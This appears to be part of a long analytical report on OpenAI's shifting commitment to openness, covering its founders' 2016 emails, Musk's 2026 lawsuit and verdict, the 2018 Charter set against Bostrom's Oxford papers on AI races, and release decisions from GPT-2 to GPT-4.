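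The exchange became public in stages. On 5 March 2024, while preparing its response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's remarks and Musk's "Yup" in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The quotation in the post's main text stops just before the words about recruitment. The collected archive includes those words but blacks out the name of the person who had written to Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), published in August, reproduces a document from the 2026 case that shows the name. The shared passages are worded identically in all three sources.

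### What OpenAI was willing to say in public

On 21 March 2016, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

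The fact-checker also asked whether OpenAI believed that putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman answered that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", and added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. A few weeks later, in the openness paper, Bostrom criticised this idea, partly because similar systems might fail together.

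OpenAI eventually put the reservation on its own website, writing on an early mission page that it expected in the long term "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In the same sentence, OpenAI promised that "we will not keep information private for private benefit", a stronger promise than any in the launch statement. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy kept a copy of the page.

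Under that promise, OpenAI was free to withhold a method because it could help someone build a weapon, as the page had announced, but not because a competitor might use it to win customers. When both reasons apply, an outsider would need to know which one decided the matter to tell whether OpenAI had kept its word.

### The emails and the openness paper

Bostrom's openness paper cites a web page dated 22 February 2016, 51 days after Sutskever's email, so it was finished after the exchange. The idea of opening early and closing later therefore appeared in OpenAI's private emails before Bostrom published his analysis of it. Altman's plan for the board to approve dangerous releases came even earlier.

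The finished paper therefore cannot have been the source of the founders' plan. Bostrom's earlier book or a private draft could still have influenced them, but the only written argument they discussed in the January exchange was Alexander's.

Hassabis, whom Bostrom thanked for his comments on the paper, links the two groups. His part in both discussions shows that the same few people were considering the same problem, but it does not show who gave the idea to whom. The two groups could easily have reached it separately, since anyone who thinks AI is harmless now but may be dangerous later has an obvious reason to consider sharing now and stopping later.

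Bostrom mentioned OpenAI mainly because openness was part of its brand. He could not have known from public sources that its founders already expected it to become less open. His general warning that a project could stop being open at any time fits OpenAI well, because the founders had already decided to keep that option.

### From recruiting researchers to buying computers

The founders' reasons for openness weakened as their view of AI research changed. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build advanced AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He thought those ideas came from the best people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. If he was right, a laboratory that attracted researchers by letting them publish was getting what it needed most.

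By June 2017 he had a different view. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, and Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware and recommended that OpenAI secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI (2024) published these emails that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

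An overwhelming advantage is hard to reconcile with Musk's original argument that no small group should have AI superpower. Musk was also becoming more worried about who might get the technology. In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI, commenting that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit business in 2018 and eventually a government project.

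OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk, so its selection probably favours its side. According to OpenAI, it and Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but they then disagreed about control. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left in February 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019.

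OpenAI's changes in structure and openness were separate, but both resulted partly from the cost of computers. Publishing attracts researchers who want recognition, but investors who provide billions of dollars usually want a product that competitors cannot copy. OpenAI could therefore have had a commercial reason to share less even if Alexander and Bostrom had been wrong about safety.

### Musk's claims and OpenAI's defence

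Musk said he had given $38 million to a charity that its leaders then turned into a business to enrich themselves. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for a purpose other than the one donors gave them for. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, faced a related claim of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

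Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the 2025 restructuring that had turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. Press reports put the damages he sought at between $100 billion and $150 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, not to him.

In March 2024 OpenAI used the January emails to argue that Musk had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". On this account, "open" referred to the benefits, which OpenAI said it was sharing through widely available products, including a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used.

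This fits Sutskever's explanation of the name, but offering a free product is a much weaker form of sharing than publishing research or sharing ownership. OpenAI decides what free users can do and can change the terms, so users get some of the benefit but none of the control that Musk's original argument required.

At the trial, OpenAI argued mainly about its structure. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI claimed that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and was suing because he could not control the company. The Decoder (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that his donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They pointed out that Musk now owned a competing AI company, xAI.

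### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reported that on 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was free to disagree, but she accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day.

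Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. It had announced its for-profit company more than two years before August 2021.

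The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Under the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether the trust claim was brought too late and, if it was, skip the questions about OpenAI's conduct. A Chinese-language legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes the form in detail, and Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports the same result. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the trust claim.

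Both sides overstated the verdict. The jury did not find that anyone had stolen a charity or that Musk had sued in bad faith. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* quotes both men.

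Even a verdict on the merits might have settled little about openness, because the claims that went to trial were mainly about whether OpenAI had misused a charity's assets for private profit. The court could have ruled against OpenAI on that question and still found that the company had no duty to publish its code, since the commitment in the certificate is so weakly worded.

### The state of the appeal

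Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, who said that advisory juries' verdicts technically have no standing with a higher court. The appeals judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's.

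Musk could not yet appeal in the ordinary way because other parts of the case were unfinished. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which federal rules allow if there is no good reason to wait. By mid-August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to the Mondaq analysis. Reports that summer of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

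The claims still to be decided are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft used restrictions on investors and exclusive deals for technology and computing power to shut out rivals. Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. Musk and xAI denied OpenAI's own claims against them in a filing on 10 August.

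On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. MLex (2026) reported that the mediation covers every claim without a final judgment, so it could include the dismissed claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose. A settlement would end the case without any court deciding whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

### Agreed policy or private reservation

OpenAI presents the January emails as evidence of a policy its founders had agreed on, and a good deal supports this. In June 2015, Altman had raised the question of what not to open-source, and Musk had agreed with him. Musk then approved both Sutskever's plan and Brockman's answer to *Wired*. This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI misled Musk about publishing its science.

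But the emails can also be read as evidence of a private reservation about the public promise. Researchers considering a job at OpenAI in December 2015 saw a statement that encouraged publication and gave no hint that this might end. Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote privately that the reason to share everything was recruitment. Someone who took a much lower salary to work openly would have wanted to know that the openness was temporary. In March, Brockman told the fact-checker that OpenAI gave research away because that was best for the world, and he didn't mention hiring.

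The two readings are compatible because they concern different people. Musk's "Yup" is good evidence of what he accepted, but he could not accept a change on behalf of recruits, other donors or the public. The public statements left room for a change of policy without announcing one. The founders do not seem to have guarded the reservation closely, since they were ready to explain it to a journalist within three months and later put it on their website. The fairest criticism is that they advertised openness prominently at the launch, when it helped them hire, and stated its limits later and less prominently.

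The emails also help OpenAI less on the lawsuit's main question. Sutskever was writing about science, and neither he nor Musk mentioned profits, investors or ownership. Sutskever's statement that everyone should benefit from AI could even support Musk's side if most of the gains went to shareholders.

The emails also don't clearly excuse secrecy for commercial reasons. Sutskever attached no conditions to his remark that it was fine not to share the science, but he was responding to an argument about unsafe AI, and he linked becoming less open to getting closer to building AI, not to having something to sell. Brockman's answer to *Wired* and the mission page are both explicit that the exception was for dangerous technology. To rely on what its founders said in 2016, OpenAI would have to show that danger was its real reason for withholding a particular model or method.

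## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 compared with the Oxford papers

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a short Charter of principles for pursuing its mission, which it described as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is less demanding than that of superintelligence in the Oxford papers. A system that did most office and factory jobs slightly better than people would be AGI, even if it never made a discovery that a good human scientist couldn't make.

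OpenAI said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. In the race model, a team with no enmity does not care who succeeds first. OpenAI was claiming to be like such a team, at least towards rivals it trusted.

### The clauses beside the papers

| OpenAI Charter | Closest point in the Oxford papers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risk should share the gains | The Charter does not mention a share, or risk as a reason for one |
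| Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | Continuity: avoid needless concentration | Bostrom and colleagues also wanted someone to be able to stabilize the world in an emergency |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | A close race leaves no time for safety work | Bostrom suggested joint ventures and shared ownership, not withdrawal |
| Stay at the cutting edge of AI | More teams usually make the race more dangerous | OpenAI treats its own capability as a condition of having influence |
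| Expect to publish less research, for safety and security reasons | Science and code: the verdict depends on the date | Bostrom's main reason is the race |
| Share more safety, policy and standards research | Safety methods: good to share | Very little |
| No clause on digital minds | Mind crime prevention and population policy | The Charter mentions a duty only to humanity |

The benefits clause covers how people use AGI, but not who owns it or receives the income. If OpenAI's system designed a cheap malaria vaccine, OpenAI could fairly claim to have used AGI for the benefit of all, even if the girl in Azerbaijan received no money for the risk she had borne. OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning it must put humanity's interests before its own, but the Charter names nobody who could enforce that duty.

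The Charter's promise to stop competing is the clause closest to Bostrom's main argument. OpenAI was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter does not mention Bostrom's other worry about a close race, that a safe system might be slower or weaker than an unsafe one.

In the race model, such a promise can reduce the risk of disaster when OpenAI is the leader's closest rival. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the nearest rival divided by the enmity between teams. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.5 ahead of everyone else. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. If OpenAI drops out, the nearest rival is 0.5 behind and the risk falls to 50%. If another team were level with OpenAI,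 the risk would stay at 80% after OpenAI dropped out.

OpenAI also promised to help the leader, which would widen the lead further. This could give the leader more time for safety work, but it would also give one project more power, and another clause commits OpenAI to avoid concentrating power unduly. The Charter leaves this conflict unresolved. Bostrom and colleagues faced the same conflict and wrote that people might prefer paths of development that give one actor a decisive advantage.

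OpenAI wrote that it would work out the details of this promise in separate agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise applies only if the other project gets close to AGI "before we do". If a rival had a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 60% chance, OpenAI could argue that it was ahead and owed the rival nothing. The rival could reply that its own chance was better than even. The promise is therefore least clear in a very close race, which is where Bostrom thought the danger was greatest.

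The other project must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter defines neither term. Bostrom had warned that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally careful. A group that believes this can easily conclude that its rivals are not careful enough to deserve its help.

The clause on technical leadership conflicts with the race argument. OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Bostrom and colleagues required policy advice to remain desirable when everyone follows it, and this clause does badly on that test. If ten safety-minded groups all decided they had to be at the front, the race would have ten more competitors. The promise to stop competing does much better, because if every developer kept it, the others would end up helping the leader.

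OpenAI reached roughly the same policy on publishing as Bostrom, for partly different reasons. In 2018 it was still publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. The Charter does not connect publishing with the race to develop advanced AI. Bostrom would have kept some research secret even if no criminal or hostile government could ever misuse it, because publication shortens the front-runner's lead.

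The publishing clause is also a prediction, with no date and no test for deciding when a result is too dangerous to share. A laboratory that published 90% of its research in 2018 would be consistent with the clause whether it published 80% or 10% in 2026. The Charter omits the earlier promise not to keep information private for private benefit, and it neither allows nor forbids secrecy for commercial reasons. It also omits the wish to share plans openly, which Fortune (2026) found in the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 and 2017.

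Under these clauses, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough to building AGI and careful enough for OpenAI to help it, and whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. The Charter gives no role to an outsider like the neutral monitor that Bostrom suggested.

### Did the papers influence the Charter?

No public draft, email or statement appears to show that anyone at OpenAI used the Oxford work to write the Charter. Most of the evidence shows only that the same people discussed the same problems, and some of it consists only of similarities between the texts.

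OpenAI's own account of the drafting is one sentence in the Charter, which describes a strategy refined over two years with "feedback from many people internal and external to OpenAI" and names none of them. Bostrom or Dafoe may have been among the outsiders, but the sentence is no evidence that they were. The two years began the month the openness paper appeared, but this is weak evidence of the paper's influence, because OpenAI was then four months old and would have needed a strategy anyway.

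The OpenAI employees thanked in the 2018 version of the desiderata paper include Jack Clark, who joined in 2016, and Paul Christiano, who joined in 2017, so both were at OpenAI when it published the Charter. This is good evidence that the two documents came from the same circle of people, but it does little to show that either influenced the other.

Bostrom and colleagues also thanked Miles Brundage, who later became a policy researcher at OpenAI. The University of Oxford employed him from 25 July 2016 to 18 August 2018, so he was still Bostrom's colleague when OpenAI published the Charter, four months before he left. His move to OpenAI cannot have brought Oxford's ideas into the Charter, although he could have commented on a draft from outside.

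In the openness paper, Bostrom thanked Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, but apparently nobody who worked at OpenAI at the time. Christiano later joined OpenAI, so at least one of its researchers had discussed Bostrom's argument with him about two years before the Charter. This is the closest personal link between the two documents, but no public record shows that Christiano helped write the Charter. Bostrom also thanked DeepMind's founders, who had the same contact with the paper, so such contact alone does not reliably predict what a company will do.

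Staff from Oxford and OpenAI also wrote together. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, grew out of a 2017 workshop. Its 26 authors included Dafoe, Flynn and Brundage from Oxford, and Clark and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. They examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could misuse AI, and one of their recommendations was to reconsider how openly researchers publish in especially sensitive areas.

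That report came out two months before the Charter and matches the phrase "safety and security concerns" better than the openness paper does. If Oxford influenced the publishing clause, it more likely did so through joint work on misuse than through Bostrom's argument about the race. But OpenAI staff co-wrote the report and may have brought the idea to it themselves, so this overlap, too, shows only that the two groups worked in the same circles.

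In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Oxford programme, Dafoe (2018) gave special thanks to Amodei and to Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expects a big push to produce superhuman capabilities in strategically important fields within six to 24 months. OpenAI's example of a trigger also looks two years ahead. Dafoe wrote his first draft in July 2017 but published the agenda four months after the Charter, so it is unclear which passage is older. Two years is also an obvious period to choose, so the resemblance does not show that either document influenced the other.

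Karnofsky provides a clearer link, but to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and was still on it when the Charter came out. According to the University of Oxford, he had named the book as one of the things that convinced him the risk from advanced AI was important. This shows that the book influenced one of OpenAI's directors, but not that either paper did, or that he shaped the Charter's wording.

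The university made that claim in its self-interested 2021 case study, which covers 2014 to 2020 and does not mention the Charter. Influence on the founding principles of a leading AI company would have been more impressive than most of the effects it listed, such as a recommendation to fund more doctoral places. But the university had to supply sources and keep within a word limit, so it may have left out an effect it could not prove or had no room for. The omission is still modest evidence against a large and well-documented influence.

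The case study describes Oxford researchers "led by Miles Brundage" as contributing to OpenAI's April 2020 report on verifiable claims, but the university's own table of staff shows that Brundage had left 20 months earlier. Dafoe and others with Oxford links did help write the report, and OpenAI announced that it would adopt several of the recommendations. A group that included Oxford researchers therefore had a documented influence on OpenAI, but this was two years after the Charter.

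The Charter's wording does not settle whether the Oxford papers influenced it either. Its most distinctive promise, to stop competing and help a rival, appears in neither paper. The fear of a careless race is in the papers, but it was already in the 2013 race model and in *Superintelligence*. The essay that OpenAI's founders discussed in January 2016 also raised the related danger of a reckless developer. Someone who had read only these earlier works could have written the Charter's sentence about late-stage competition. OpenAI employed people who knew Oxford's arguments well, so those arguments probably reached the drafters in some form. But no public evidence shows that the Charter would have been different without the two papers.

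### The Charter after the 2025 restructuring

The full Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter from September 2026, treats the Charter's definition of AGI as still in place. OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn or amended any clause.

In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that split it into a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation. The foundation owns about a quarter of the corporation's stock, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The board of such a corporation generally decides how to weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. This is difficult to reconcile with the Charter's primary duty to humanity, unless the board always gives humanity the greater weight.

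Opponents of the restructuring cited the Charter in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* as evidence that OpenAI's competitive and financial goals ranked below its charitable purpose. This is a fair reading of the clause on fiduciary duty, although OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to need "substantial resources". The Charter requires OpenAI to minimise conflicts of interest that could stop everyone from benefiting, but it does not rule out investors.

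OpenAI also deleted the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The mission sentence in the Charter never contained that word, but OpenAI did commit itself in the Charter to building safe AGI and doing the research this requires. The scholar Ebrahim told Fortune that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, and that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

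In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles in addition to the Charter. Altman (2026) listed them in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. By June, OpenAI (2026) described its work in its public policy agenda as "guided by five core principles", meaning these five. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or explain whether its promises still applied.

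Some of the Charter survives in the new text. Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power and that "key decisions about AI" should not be left to laboratories alone. The second point goes further than the Charter, in which OpenAI kept those decisions for itself. The new principles do not mention publishing research. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the focus had shifted since 2018 toward economic and social questions. The Decoder pointed out that, under the principle of adaptability, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course.

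The promise to stop competing has no direct successor. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise because it covers governments and could mean pausing OpenAI's work even when no rival is ahead. But it is weaker because Altman described an expectation rather than a commitment, and OpenAI would not have to stop competing.

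OpenAI has apparently never explained what would trigger the old promise beyond the example in the Charter. It has not published an estimate of any rival's chances, named a project that would qualify or described an agreement with one. OpenAI calls the example only "typical", so a rival that met it could not be sure of OpenAI's help.

By September 2026 it was unclear whether the promise still applied. Tech Trenches, citing Axios, reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". If OpenAI has already built AGI, the promise has expired, because no rival can come close before OpenAI does. Otherwise the promise still stands, and OpenAI ought to be watching for rivals that meet the condition.

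The Charter's definition could in principle decide between these possibilities, but OpenAI did not apply it. Tech Trenches noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would not have proved that Astra was AGI, since the test covers single tasks rather than whole jobs, but it would have been more relevant than scores in mathematics or hacking. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is too indefinite for a promise that depends on how close someone is to AGI.

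Altman discussed a related idea with his staff that autumn. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the talk, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarised it. One possibility, which Altman attributed to Hassabis, was to merge the leading laboratories' work in an international consortium. Altman reportedly preferred an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, called domination by a single company "terrible", and said OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. A consortium would end the race much as the Charter's promise would, but OpenAI would join its rivals instead of giving way to one of them.

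OpenAI has publicly moved towards rules that would slow all developers down together. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that in September Altman supported shared standards and independent auditors, while insisting that pacing AI did not mean stopping it. Two months later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

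They argued that shared standards were needed so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them. Bostrom raised a very similar concern in 2016. But they also wanted an industry where many companies succeed, whereas the Charter's promise would leave fewer companies competing. Shared standards would slow careless companies as well as careful ones, which OpenAI's withdrawal could not do. Such standards require rivals or governments to agree, while OpenAI could keep its promise without anyone's permission.

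## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI withheld a major model, GPT-2, on safety grounds for the first time. It eventually released that model in full, but it kept most of its later ones private and sold access to them. At first it cited the danger of misuse. By 2020 it was also citing the cost of its research, and by 2023 it was citing competition too.

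### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 could write reasonable passages on familiar subjects about half the time. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

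OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news articles, spam or messages that impersonated someone. It quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less and suggested that withholding GPT-2 might be an early case. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but believed that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes this as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

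OpenAI then released larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before the November release, it gave the full model to partners it had chosen itself, including four research organisations that studied misuse, bias and the detection of generated text. The 2021 survey recommends that a neutral board choose such partners, because an auditor who depends on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

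A staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

### What OpenAI found during the delay

OpenAI described the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and in two shorter updates. By November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so. This is only weak evidence that the full model was harmless, since the public had only had the smaller versions until then and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

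One of the partners, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that GPT-2 could be misused by fine-tuning it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it.

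OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and published it even though this would help some people evade it. When generated text is rare, most of the articles such a detector flags can be genuine. Suppose a website receives a million articles and GPT-2 wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of article would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine articles, so about five in six flagged articles would be genuine. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged articles in the same example would be genuine.

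By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers showed similar restraint, including Hugging Face, which decided not to release the large version, and the start-up AI21, which published only a small variant of its own model. That same month, two graduate students at Brown University rebuilt the full model and published it. *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes that neither had a background in language modelling, although it also claims that nobody could replicate the results without OpenAI's code and training details. The delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months.

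### Publicity or practice

Some critics accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to make it look more impressive. The February announcement attracted attention and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Sutskever's reason for openness in 2016 had been recruitment, but withholding a model as too dangerous to release could also attract researchers.

A former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). In late 2016, the intern had searched the output of an earlier dialogue system for a single plausible sentence, and was therefore shocked by GPT-2's coherent story about English-speaking unicorns. The intern knew some of the researchers and was not a neutral judge, but the comparison suggests that the researchers' surprise at the model was genuine, although a company sincerely worried about a model can also enjoy the publicity.

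A more practical dispute was whether the danger was new, since people could already fake photographs with Photoshop and society had coped. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejects the comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching organisation fast.ai, makes a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, though its author did not claim to know which side was right.

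OpenAI's best defence was that the staged release of GPT-2 was practice for releasing more powerful models. From the start, it called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. By November other organisations had built larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI still completed its plan, to give developers of future powerful models "a test case of a full staged release process". This aim explains why OpenAI took so much care over a fairly weak model, but it does not show that the later stages made anyone safer.

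Bostrom's main argument against openness, that it could reduce the time available to make a superintelligence safe, hardly applies to GPT-2. OpenAI was worried about spammers and propagandists, and Bostrom had judged almost any increase in openness desirable from a near-term perspective. His one-sentence note about starting closed fits much better, because OpenAI could publish the weights in November if the smaller versions caused no trouble, but could not have withdrawn them if it had published them in February. OpenAI also shared its findings on misuse and detection, as Bostrom recommended for safety work.

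People with ties to Oxford also contributed to the February announcement. Dafoe gave feedback on a draft, and Brundage, who had left Oxford six months earlier, co-wrote it. Both had worked with several of the other co-authors on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI, which covered the kind of harm that OpenAI now cited.

### GPT-3 and the move to a paid service

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The paper set out the architecture of eight versions of the model, the settings for training them and the mixture of texts, although it did not identify two of the collections of books. With this information, a reader could estimate how much computing power a copy would need. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. GPT-3 learned from 300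 billion tokens, so the total is about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³

calculations, very close to the figure that OpenAI reported. The paper also contained bad news about misuse. When people tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by humans, they were right about 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's answer. At first customers had to apply and wait for approval. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing a service over open source: the revenue would help pay for its research, the model was too large and expensive for most people to run, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. For example, OpenAI could close the account of a customer who used the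 service to generate thousands of fake product reviews, but it could not stop someone from doing the same with a copy of the model on their own computers.

All three reasons are plausible, but only the last concerns safety. Controlling access to prevent misuse also has a commercial advantage, because a service that can exclude spammers can also exclude anyone who does not pay. OpenAI had accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, while other customers kept their access through the API. OpenAI's need for money explains this exclusivity, which a fear of misuse does not.

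The openness paper's economic analysis explains this decision better than its discussion of safety does. OpenAI published most of the science behind GPT-3 and charged for the use of complementary assets, namely the model's weights and the computers that ran it. The GPT-3 paper still helped competitors considerably. In August 2021 AI21 offered a commercial model with 178 billion parameters, and in May 2022 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of a model the same size as GPT-3.

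Such weights became available outside OpenAI after about two years, compared with six months for GPT-2, even though OpenAI had described both models in detail. The difference was probably mostly due to money and computing power. This supports Bostrom's expectation that developers who share their methods will still differ in hardware, and it shows how much protection a company can get by withholding only the weights.

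### GPT-4 and the end of technical disclosure

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a technical report nearly 100 pages long. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware and computing power, how it built the data set, and the training method. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation above for GPT-4 because OpenAI published neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens.

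Sutskever told The Verge the next day that competition was the more pressing reason for the decision, since GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build and many others wanted to do the same. He said safety was not yet as important a reason but would become one. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was eventually going to be extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

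His answer is hard to reconcile with his email of January 2016, which said that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the short term. He had already planned for OpenAI to become less open later, so by 2023 it was doing roughly what he had proposed. He may have come to think that even early openness was a mistake, or he may have been describing the old public position. Either way, he confirmed that OpenAI was withholding information mainly for competitive reasons, although its early mission page had promised not to withhold information for private benefit.

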